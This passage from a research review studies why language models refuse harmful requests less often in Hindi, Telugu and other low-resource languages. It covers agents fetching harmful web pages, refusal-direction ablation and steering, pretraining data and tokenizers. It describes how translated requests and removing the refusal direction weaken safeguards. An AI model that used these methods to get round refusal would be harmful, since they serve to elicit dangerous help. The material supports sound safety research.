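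### Agents that fetch web pages

A model that works as an agent can write answers and also take actions, such as fetching a web page. In their main experiment, Nawal and colleagues translated 296 harmful requests but not the English web pages that contained the requested help. Each of the ten models could refuse before fetching the page or after reading it.

On average, the models fetched the page for 47% of the English requests and 58% of the Hindi ones, and the rate was higher in Hindi for nine of the ten models. The next table gives average percentages for the small open models and the commercial ones. The last column combines the two stages to show the share of requests that ended in a harmful answer.

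| Models | Request language | Page fetched | Harmful answers after fetching | Harmful answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | English | 62 | 64 | 39 |
| Four small open models | Hindi | 83 | 56 | 46 |
| Four commercial models | English | 39 | 47 | 18 |
| Four commercial models | Hindi | 43 | 65 | 28 |

More requests to the small models end in harm in Hindi because the models fetch many more pages, even though a smaller share of their answers after fetching is harmful. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that fetched fewer pages in Hindi, 44% compared with 49%, but the harmful share of its answers after fetching rose from 21% to 49%.

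The commercial models also used the tool more often when the request contained no web address and only asked them to consult the web. They used it for 15% of harmful requests in English and for at least 24% in each of six other languages, including Hindi.

In all of these tests, the developer's instructions and the tool description were in English. When the team translated them into Hindi or one of three other languages, the commercial models fetched pages for another 6 to 12 percent of the harmful requests. An Indian company that writes its assistant's instructions in Hindi would make the same change.

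## How models represent refusal across languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Telugu that it refuses in English, it may have failed to represent the Telugu request as harmful, or it may have represented it as harmful and answered anyway. These failures need different fixes, but refusal rates cannot distinguish them. Researchers therefore try to do so by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the request and the reply.

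### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers, each of which produces 3,584 numbers per token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions.

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in this space largely controls whether a model refuses an English request. To find it, a researcher gives the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activations near the end of each request, and subtracts one average from the other:

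refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Suppose each token had only two numbers, which averaged (4, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first would give the direction (3, 0), so only the first number would matter. Researchers repeat this calculation at many layers and keep the vector that affects refusal most. They score a new request by how far its activations lie along this vector, and harmful requests usually score higher. Adding the vector to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, even when the request is harmless.

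The same calculation works in any language. Researchers compare the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

### Registering harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the two failures differ. The study used English requests and three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A chat program adds a few fixed tokens after each request to mark where the user's text ends. Before these tokens, the models' activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but after them the activations grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

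When the models answered a harmful request, their activations before the fixed tokens resembled those for harmful requests they refused, so the models had still represented the request as harmful. After the fixed tokens, their activations resembled those for harmless requests they answered.

The team then took harmless requests and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction, computed before the fixed tokens, tended to change the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction, computed after them, tended to leave the answer at no. The two directions therefore have different effects, although both can make a model refuse.

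Many studies of other languages don't separate harmfulness from refusal so carefully. They subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and call the resulting vector a refusal direction in some papers and a harmfulness direction in others. Since the models refuse most of the harmful English requests, the vector may reflect both harmfulness and refusal.

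### Fourteen languages, none of them Indian

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* extended the method to 14 languages. The team translated 572 harmful English requests into the other 13 languages with Google Translate and measured how often three models complied in each language. In English, the compliance rates were 0.4% for Gemma-2-9B, 1.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In Yoruba, a West African language, they were 56.6%, 82.9% and 74.0%. No other language tested had a rate above 30%.

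The refusal directions were close to parallel across languages. Removing the English direction weakened refusal in the other languages too, which suggests that the languages share much of the same refusal mechanism. Adding the English direction brought compliance rates close to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba it only reduced Gemma's rate from 58% to 28%.

If the refusal direction is shared across languages, some other difference must explain why refusal fails more often outside English. The team points to how well models separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In English, the two kinds of request form distinct groups of activations, but in other languages the groups lie closer together or overlap. Harmful requests that the models did not refuse lay between the two groups.

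To measure this, the team used the silhouette score. For one request, let a be the average distance from its activation to the others in its own group, and b the average distance to those in the other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score is the average of s over all requests. It approaches 1 for two tight groups that lie far apart, and 0 for groups that overlap completely.

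English had the highest silhouette score in all three models, but in the other languages the score alone was a poor predictor of how often a model refused. In Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.317 versus 0.218), yet the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The team's explanation is that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that still lies too close to the harmless ones.

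### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that set with very few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). The table shows her results for harmful requests. The resource classes use the same 0-to-5 scale as the table of scheduled languages, and a dash marks a figure she did not report.

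| Language | Resource class | Compliance (%) | Silhouette score | Compliance with the English direction added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9 | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7 | 0.169 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5 | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9 | 0.046 | 41 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0 | 0.065 | 43 |

Strengthening the English refusal direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. This is consistent with the shared direction working better in languages the model handles better.

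Not all of this compliance was harmful. In Belarusian, the judge counted only 16% of the requests as successful attacks. Some of the compliance in Bashkir and Tajik may also be useless text. Ivanova checked all the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which gives little protection against errors in Bashkir.

At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. The two were more alike several layers later, and the Tajik direction best matched the English one several layers earlier. Comparing languages at one fixed layer can therefore miss a similarity that appears at another layer.

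The low silhouette scores also don't prove that the model fails to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The score depends on distances across all dimensions, most of which may be unrelated to harm. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful and harmless averages differ by 4 along a single direction. Typical distances are then √200 = 14.1 within a group and √216 = 14.7 between groups, so the silhouette score is only about 0.04, close to Bashkir's. But along that direction, a random harmful request has a higher value than a random harmless one 99.8% of the time, so a model could in principle use it to refuse very accurately.

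### Does the model register harm in Hindi and Telugu?

Testing this requires measuring how well harmful and harmless requests separate along the relevant direction. Researchers often use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended the 14-language set to 23 languages, including Hindi. They computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all the others. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the low-resource languages and well above chance in the rest. Yet models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and only 43.9% in the low-resource ones.

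Hindi was in the middle group. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Hindi | Harmless, English | Harmless, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9 | 92.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 66.3 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7 | 67.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Aziz and colleagues conclude that many failures happen after the model has detected harm. In low-resource languages, harmful requests still tend to score higher than harmless ones, but their scores shift downwards, so fewer reach the level at which the model refuses. If that is the main problem, a developer may be able to fix refusal without teaching the model a new concept of harm.

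The refusal rates depend on the judge. Gemma refused 66.6% of the harmful Yoruba requests according to this team's judge, GPT-4o-mini, but only 43.4% according to the judge in the 14-language study, which read English translations of the answers. In a human check, most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were answers it wrongly labeled as refusals. The AUC values don't depend on either judge.

They depend on the choice of harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues compared requests for dangerous help with ordinary instructions, which differ in topic and wording as well as in harm. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) made a similar comparison, then replaced the ordinary instructions with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For each comparison, they trained a simple classifier on English activations and applied it to other languages, including Hindi and Telugu.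 The table shows the AUC.

| Model | Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Look-alike harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | English | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | Hindi | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | Telugu | 0.977 | 0.804 |

When harmful requests in Telugu were paired with similar-looking harmless ones, Qwen's activations ranked the harmless request as more harmful about one time in five. Accuracy dropped much less in Hindi. This suggests that models partly fail to detect harm in Telugu, and that the failure doesn't show up in tests that use ordinary harmless requests.

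Balani and Panda contradict themselves when describing their look-alike data, calling the 200 requests in the harmful group safe. This is probably a slip, since the requests come from XSTest, an English test set with 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. If the description were accurate, the experiment would not measure harm.

Translation is a more serious concern. Harmless look-alikes often depend on English idiom, as in a question about how to kill the lights. Translating "kill" literally may produce a Telugu request that is no longer clearly harmless. Balani and Panda checked quality by translating the requests back into English and comparing the letters with those of the original. Telugu scored about as well as Vietnamese and Arabic, which lost far less separation. But a literal translation of "kill" can come back as "kill" in English, so the check would miss this kind of error. A Telugu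 speaker would need to read the requests before the 0.79 could count as firm evidence about the model.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, trained a separate classifier in each language to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They made each harmless request by replacing the harmful phrase in a harmful one, so length and sentence structure stayed the same. For the group of languages that includes Hindi, the AUC was at least 0.85 through most of the network in all three models they tested, even where the models often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in late layers. The classifiers may have learned the replaced words more than the idea of harm, but the result supports the view that information about harm is usually present in Hindi and can be missing in languages with fewer resources.

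A test of four African languages found much less in common with English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* measured how much of the English direction reappears in the difference between harmful and harmless requests in another language:

retained share = (English direction · other direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. With literal translations, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, the exception being Swahili in Llama, at 27%. These results conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who could still separate harmful from harmless requests in Swahili and Amharic. The African study used different requests and reported its main results at a single layer, and Ivanova's results for Bashkir suggest that the choice of layer can matter a lot.

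Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer harmful requests in Hindi than in English, but slightly more harmless ones. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests had both shifted downwards and nothing else had changed, the models would have refused fewer of both. Poorer separation between the two sets of scores would produce the observed pattern, although confused replies that a judge counts as refusals could explain part of it.

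### Five Indian languages in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan (2026) give the most detailed account of Indian languages in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They examined Sarvam-30B in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. This open model from Sarvam AI writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, and computed separate directions for harm and refusal.

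In the middle of the network, the harm directions of the five Indian languages (three Indo-Aryan and two Dravidian) had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with English. These values are far higher than those in the African study. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every language, which matches the finding of Zhao and colleagues that models encode harm and refusal separately.

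The languages differed more towards the end of the network. Most layers of Sarvam-30B contain 128 small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to six of them. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely linked to harm in each language. Each Indian language shared five to seven of these experts with English in the middle of the network, but at most two in the last layer. They suggest that a common signal of harm may lead to refusal by different routes in different languages, so refusal could fail in one language while still working in others. This evidence is correlational and does not show that the change of experts causes any missed refusal.

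Strengthening the harm direction while the model answered in the Indian languages turned 65% of the harmful answers in the sample into refusals (95% interval 50% to 78%). The model refused only 4% of the harmless requests under the same change. A random vector of the same size produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests.

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but their measurements leave room for doubt. The difference between harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English, compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and a classifier identified harm about 7 percentage points more accurately in English. Strengthening the harm signal should restore refusal whether the later steps respond too weakly to it or the signal was too weak to begin with. The paper doesn't give Sarvam-30B's refusal rates by language,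 so readers can't check whether the languages with weaker signals also had more failures.

Sarvam-30B's reasoning may also make its languages look more alike than they would in other models. When it answers in an Indian language, 90% to 95% of the characters in its reasoning are basic Latin, which suggests it reasons mostly in English. A model that answers directly in Tamil might depend more on how it represents Tamil.

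### From these models to the scheduled languages

Together, these studies measured activations in six scheduled languages: Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. The Hindi results come from several models and consistently show that information about harm is usually present even when a model does not refuse. The Telugu results come from machine-translated requests in two small models. The results for Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam all come from Sarvam-30B, which its developer built for Indian languages. They may not hold for a general model such as Llama, which may have been trained on much less text in those languages.

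All six languages are in resource classes 3 to 5. The eight scheduled languages in class 1, among them Maithili, Santali and Bodo, are in the same class as Bashkir and Tajik, so Ivanova's results are a reason to expect weak refusal in them, though we can't use those results to estimate a compliance rate for Maithili. Maithili shares a script and much vocabulary with Hindi, which might help a model connect the two, as Belarusian's closeness to Russian may have done. Tajik is close to Persian but uses a different script, and Qwen2.5-14B complied with 92% of the harmful requests in it. Santali has neither of Maithili's advantages, since it is unrelated to Hindi and has its own script.

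This method also requires access to a model's weights. Outside researchers can apply it to Sarvam-30B or Qwen, but not to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. For those, only the developers can check whether a model gave a harmful answer in Telugu because it failed to represent the request as harmful.

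## Scarce pretraining data as a cause

The most common explanation for weak refusal outside English is a shortage of pretraining text. A model trained on little Santali text forms only weak links between Santali words and the concepts it learned from English. A harmful request in Santali then produces activations unlike those of its English version, and the model doesn't recognize it as harmful. Safety training taught the model to refuse requests it recognizes as harmful, so it answers this one. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, explains failures in those languages in much the same way.

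The middle step is the most doubtful. Aziz, Hanif and Koto found that models usually still rank harmful requests above harmless ones in low-resource languages, even when they answer them. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found much less of the English refusal signal in four African languages, but it also suggests that the models encode the harmful concepts and fail to connect them to refusal. Its evidence is a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 between literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the requests. A model with a crude grasp of a language might produce similarities that high for almost any two sentences in it.

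If scarce pretraining text causes the language gap, the gap should be larger for languages with less text, and further pretraining in a language should narrow it.

### Text available in Indian languages

Most developers don't publish how much text in each language their models trained on, so researchers rely on public collections instead. Common Crawl, the source of many of these collections, acknowledges that its data is biased towards English. FineWeb, a filtered English collection, has more than 14 trillion words. *FineWeb2* (2025), its counterpart for other languages, has 11.17 billion words of Hindi, less than a thousandth as much. Both counts appear in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat.

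Much of the other available text is machine translation. *IndicLLMSuite* (Khan, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sangraha, a collection for Indian languages with about 118 billion tokens of native web text and 139 billion translated from English. FineWeb2 and a related collection of PDF text add about 95 billion native tokens, some of which may duplicate Sangraha's. The 2.83-trillion-token corpus that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released in October 2026 covers all 22 scheduled languages and consists entirely of translations from English.

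The next table compares each language's estimated share of web pages with the amount of translated text in the new corpus, excluding text in Latin letters. The web estimates come from *www state of multilingualism* by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet. The lowest share it lists is 0.56% of all web pages, and a dash marks a language that isn't listed.

| Language | Web pages, all sites (%) | Web pages, popular sites (%) | Translated text, counted in the English originals (billions of tokens) | Same text after translation (billions of tokens) |
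|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.08 | 21.77 | – | – |
| Hindi | 3.77 | 0.75 | 118.1 | 149.3 |
| Bengali | 1.48 | 0.33 | 114.0 | 138.9 |
| Marathi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 114.4 | 152.8 |
| Tamil | – | – | 110.5 | 157.5 |
| Odia | – | – | 109.3 | 320.1 |
| Dogri | – | – | 23.4 | 39.9 |
| Bodo | – | – | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Santali | – | – | 8.3 | 40.8 |
| Manipuri | – | – | 6.6 | 50.1 |

English has about 5 times as many web pages as Hindi by one estimate and 29 times as many by another. In the FineWeb collections, the ratio of English to Hindi is over a thousand, perhaps because their filters discard different shares of the two languages. Any study that relates safety to the amount of Hindi text therefore depends heavily on the source of its figures.

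Counting tokens after translation is misleading too, because the tokenizer splits some scripts into many more pieces than others. Manipuri has a third as much translated text as Hindi by that count, but only about an eighteenth as much when the English originals are counted instead.

Odia has nearly as much translated text as Hindi because the team chose to translate about the same amount into each of twelve priority languages. The translations differ in quality, though, and the translating model had to revise its first attempt for 29% of the Odia tokens but only 5% of the Hindi ones. For Santali, Bodo, Dogri, Manipuri and six other languages, the team hasn't yet established how well its automatic quality scores match native speakers' judgments. It also produced the Manipuri text in Bengali script and converted it letter by letter to Meitei script, which merges some letters that are distinct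 in Bengali.

The new corpus appeared too late to influence the models in the safety tests described so far. If scarce data explains those models' gaps, the scarce data was mainly native text and older translations.

### Language gaps and the amount of text

Averages over groups of languages fit the first prediction. In the 2023 pilot by Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers far more often in the languages with the least web text. Ivanova found the highest compliance rates in the two least-resourced languages she tested, Bashkir and Tajik.

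Individual languages often don't fit this explanation. In MultiJail, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers far more often in Bengali than in Swahili and Javanese, which are in the same resource tier. *Soteria* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing unsafe answers, attributes high rates in low-resource languages to their small share of the training data. But in its tests without the method, Llama 3.1's unsafe-response rates were 13% in Bengali and Tamil and 11% in Telugu, even though Bengali has more than twice Telugu's share of web pages.

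*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* reports mixed results across four open models. As predicted, Qwen3-32B refused harmful requests most often in English, followed by Hindi, Bengali and Telugu, the same order as the languages' shares of web pages. Gemma-3-27B showed the opposite pattern, refusing least often in English. Sarvam-M's refusal rate varied little between languages, possibly because of Sarvam AI's further training in Indian languages, but the team didn't test the base model, Mistral Small, for comparison.

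Alibaba and Google presumably drew on much the same web to train Qwen3 and Gemma, so the general scarcity of Telugu text can't explain why the models differ. Google may have included more Telugu in its training data than Alibaba did, or the companies' safety training may differ.

### Shen and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2

Shen and colleagues saw the gap in GPT-4's answers but had no access to the model's training, so to look for the cause they trained a model themselves. They started with the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training. They used five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). Urdu is the only scheduled language among them.

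The team used a translation model to translate an English safety dataset into the other nine languages, so that each language had the same examples. They first trained Llama 2 to produce the ethical replies in this data, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model also trained on all ten languages. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. They used GPT-4 to label each answer, in English translation, as harmful, harmless or irrelevant.

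The paper's "harmful rate" leaves out irrelevant answers:

harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + harmless answers)

The table gives average percentages for the high-resource and low-resource groups. The last two columns give the unsafe-response rate across all answers, calculated from the paper's results for each language.

| Version of Llama 2 | Relevant answers, high | Relevant answers, low | Harmful rate, high | Harmful rate, low | Unsafe-response rate, high | Unsafe-response rate, low |
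|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 33.0 | 24.8 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 25 | 20 |
| Supervised training | 37.8 | 28.2 | 57.4 | 70.6 | 22 | 20 |
| With reinforcement learning | 33.8 | 23.6 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 22 | 18 |
| Meta's chat version | 90.8 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 57.0 | 32 | 21 |

Before safety training, the harmful rate was only 3 points higher in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. Supervised training widened the difference to 13 points, although every language had the same examples. Training on Kamba examples alone didn't help in Kamba, where the harmful rate went from 74% to 75%, while training on English examples alone halved the English rate from 86% to 43%. Shen and colleagues therefore rule out an imbalance in the safety data and conclude that the problem probably comes from the small amount of low-resource text in pretraining.

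The reward model's failure fits this conclusion. It was supposed to score ethical replies above harmful ones, and it did so 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in the low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. In Urdu, reinforcement learning raised the harmful rate from 68% to 80%.

But equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal quality. The translation model was small, and its Kamba or Igbo translations may have been too poor to preserve the difference between an ethical reply and a harmful one. A reward model trained on such text would perform at chance level however much Kamba it had seen in pretraining. Nobody checked the translations by hand, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of scarce pretraining text from that of bad safety data.

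The paper also overstates the improvement in the high-resource languages by 3 points throughout, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4% instead of 77.4%. *LSR* repeats the result for Meta's chat version as a reduction of about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. The rates in the table give reductions of 42 and 23 percentage points, which is still a large difference between the groups.

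Later work supports parts of the conclusion, since models separate harmful from harmless requests more reliably in Hindi than in Yoruba, which has far less text. But if Aziz and colleagues are right that most failures in low-resource languages happen after a model has detected harm, better representations alone may not restore refusal. Wang and colleagues attribute Llama 2's advantage over Vicuna outside English to its stronger base model. This is weak evidence for the pretraining explanation, because Meta also gave Llama 2 much more safety training than Vicuna received.

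### More text also makes harmful answers usable

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Meta's chat model had a lower unsafe-response rate, the share of all answers that were harmful, in low-resource languages (21%) than in high-resource ones (32%). The rate was 22% in Urdu and 27% in English. The harmful rate, which counts only relevant answers, was higher in the low-resource languages, but only 37% of the model's answers in those languages were relevant.

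More pretraining text should therefore have two opposing effects. It should help the model recognise harmful requests, and it should help the model answer them. If f is the share of answers that are relevant and h is the harmful rate, then

unsafe-response rate = f × h

If more text raised f in the low-resource languages to 90.8%, the level in the high-resource group, the harmful rate would have to fall from 57% to about 23% to keep the unsafe-response rate at 21%. Even in English, the harmful rate of Meta's chat version was 30%. As such a model learned more Urdu, it might well give Urdu speakers more harmful content even while becoming safer by the paper's measure.

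The effect is more limited in stronger models. GPT-4 already gave relevant answers to 72% of the Urdu requests, so in such a model, better refusal would soon outweigh any further gain in fluency.

The first prediction is therefore clearer for refusal than for harmful content. As pretraining text in a language increases, a model should refuse harmful requests more often, but its unsafe-response rate may rise before it falls. Vicuna's negative language gap in Bengali fits this pattern for languages with little text.

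### Safety before and after further pretraining

Further pretraining improves a model's ability in Indian languages. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, one of NVIDIA's models scored 47.1 on an exam benchmark in ten Indian languages and English, and about 62 after further training that included 45 billion tokens of native Indian-language text. In a separate experiment with Punjabi, adding 10 billion tokens of translated text to the available web text raised the score on a mathematics test from 66.7 to 78.2, but using 30 billion instead added less than 2 more points. The paper's new benchmark suite covers chat, reasoning, coding and translation, but doesn't list refusal among the abilities it tests.

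Shen and colleagues gave the same supervised safety training to Llama 2 and to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual data. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both the low-resource languages (68.2% compared with 70.6%) and the high-resource languages (55.0% compared with 57.4%), so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points. The paper presents the lower rate in the low-resource languages as evidence that more low-resource text helps, but it doesn't report how much of ALMA's extra text was in any of the five low-resource languages.

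Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, tested more Indian languages. They trained separate copies of the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on Bengali, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu and three languages from outside India, using up to 250,000 web documents per language. They also added 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary and updated only the outer layers of the network. The training text contained no conversations or safety data.

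The adapted models mostly did better than the originals on three safety tests translated into the seven languages. One version, which merges the adapted weights with those of the original chat model, improved in every case, by between 1.4 and 20 points on average across the languages. The exceptions were two other versions of Llama 3.1, which scored 11 and 14 points lower than the original on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions.

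None of the three tests measures refusal. The two other than TruthfulQA check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benign sentence than to a hateful one. A model can improve at that by learning the language, and these models learned a good deal of it. The merged version of Qwen2.5 solved 35% of a set of mathematics problems in Telugu, up from 6%. The merged models also became worse at following English instructions, and refusal depends partly on following instructions. They could have become better at recognising hateful Telugu while becoming less likely to refuse a harmful request in it.

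Further training of any kind can weaken refusal. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the attack success rate for models with ordinary safety tuning nearly quadrupled after further training on harmless mathematics problems. The rate barely changed for models whose pretraining had included safety material. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), as reviewed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, found that safety can also decline after training on new or invented languages, even when the data is harmless. Model merging may limit the damage, but *BYOL* (2026), which uses it to adapt models to low-resource languages, describes it as unlikely to guarantee safety in many languages.

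If a model refuses fewer Telugu requests after further pretraining in Telugu, that is not evidence against the scarcity explanation, because the extra training may have eroded refusal in every language. A fair test would train one copy of the model on extra Telugu text and another on the same amount of extra English text. If the Telugu copy then refused more Telugu requests than the English copy, the Telugu text would be the likely reason. Applying the same safety training to both copies afterwards, as Shen and colleagues did with ALMA and Llama 2, would reduce the erosion problem.

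### Limits of comparing a dozen languages

Most of the evidence for the scarcity explanation compares languages that differ in much more than their amount of text. For example, Qwen2.5-72B has lower refusal rates in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Telugu has less web text than Hindi or Bengali, but Tamil, Telugu and Kannada are also Dravidian rather than Indo-Aryan languages, and the length limit cut off many of the model's answers in them. Alibaba may also have used less safety data in these languages. Any of these causes could explain the lower refusal rates.

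Suppose a researcher had refusal rates in twelve languages and wanted to estimate the separate effects of text and safety data. If the correlation between the two causes is ρ, the uncertainty of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

If the amounts of pretraining text and safety data have a correlation of 0.9, the margins of error for their estimated effects are 2.3 times as wide as they would be if the two were uncorrelated. A correlation that high is plausible if developers write safety data mainly for languages with plenty of text. With only twelve languages, the margins would be wide even without this correlation. A simple correlation between text and refusal has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and adding script and language family to the analysis leaves less information for each estimate.

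Machine translation systems and automated judges also tend to make more mistakes in languages with little text, so some of the apparent effect of scarcity on refusal may come from bad translations and wrong labels. Researchers don't know how much text in each language the models were trained on. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, the developers of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 haven't disclosed the language mix of their training data.

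Comparing well-chosen pairs of languages would be more informative than testing more languages. Maithili and Bodo are both written in Devanagari and both in resource class 1, but only Maithili is related to Hindi. If a model refused harmful requests nearly as reliably in Maithili as in Hindi but much less reliably in Bodo, relatedness to a better-resourced language would probably matter more than the amount of text in the language itself.

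Experiments that vary only the amount of pretraining text would be better still. NVIDIA has already trained three versions of one model, with 10%, 20% and 30% Indian-language text. Researchers could give all three the same safety training, then test them on the same harmful and harmless requests in each language. This would show directly whether more text improves refusal.

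## Tokenizers, native scripts and romanised text as a cause

Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from a sample that is mostly English, so it breaks text in other languages into more and smaller pieces. This fragmentation is the second proposed cause of the language gap. A dangerous word that is a single token in English may become several meaningless fragments in Odia, and the model may fail to connect those fragments with refusal.

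### How byte-pair encoding works

Most current models use byte-level byte-pair encoding. In UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, an English letter takes one byte, but a character in Devanagari, Tamil or Ol Chiki (the script of Santali) takes three. The word "water" takes 5 bytes in English, 12 in Hindi (पानी), 21 in Tamil (தண்ணீர்) and 9 in Santali (ᱫᱟᱜ).

The method starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in the sample text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, often between 130,000 and 260,000 tokens. For example, if "t" and "h" are often neighbors, "th" becomes a token, and later "th" and "e" may combine into "the".

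Most common English words end up as single tokens. A Tamil word may too, if the tokenizer's training sample contained enough Tamil. If the sample contained almost no Santali, training may never join even the three bytes of one letter, and the three-letter Santali word for water then takes nine tokens.

Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, gives token counts for an Odia sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state". His tokenizer splits it into 21 tokens. Sarvam-M's tokenizer, whose vocabulary is the same size, produces 99 because it has no token for any Odia letter and encodes each one as three bytes.

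For Hindi, Tamil and Santali, the best counts come from Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. They used 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into many languages, including every scheduled language except Bodo, Dogri and Konkani. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the average English sentence takes 26.09 tokens. The same content takes 1.57 times as many in Hindi, 1.98 times as many in Tamil and 13.72 times as many in Santali:

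Hindi: 26.09 × 1.57 = 41 tokens

Tamil: 26.09 × 1.98 = 52 tokens

Santali: 26.09 × 13.72 = 358 tokens

Short everyday sentences can do better than these averages. A five-word Marathi sentence about going to the market takes only six tokens.

### Fragmentation in current tokenizers

The next table shows the approximate number of tokens in the average sentence for other tokenizers, with numbers above 100 rounded to the nearest ten.

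| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Tamil | Odia | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 26 | 130 | 200 | 330 | 340 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 26 | 41 | 52 | 130 | 360 |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 27 | 120 | 160 | 260 | 240 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 | 74 | 81 | 150 | 170 |
| Sarvam-M | 27 | 49 | 59 | 350 | 340 |
| Sarvam-1 | 31 | 35 | 35 | 44 | 360 |
| Sarvam-30B | 26 | 35 | 39 | 38 | 48 |

OpenAI's change of vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut the number of tokens needed for Hindi text by two-thirds and for Tamil by three-quarters, but slightly increased it for Santali. Sarvam AI's newest tokenizer, which Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B share, has the most even token counts across languages. It needs at most 2.5 times as many tokens as English in any of the 25 combinations of Indian language and script that Arimbur and colleagues tested. Sarvam-M does not benefit from this tokenizer because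 it uses Mistral AI's unchanged.

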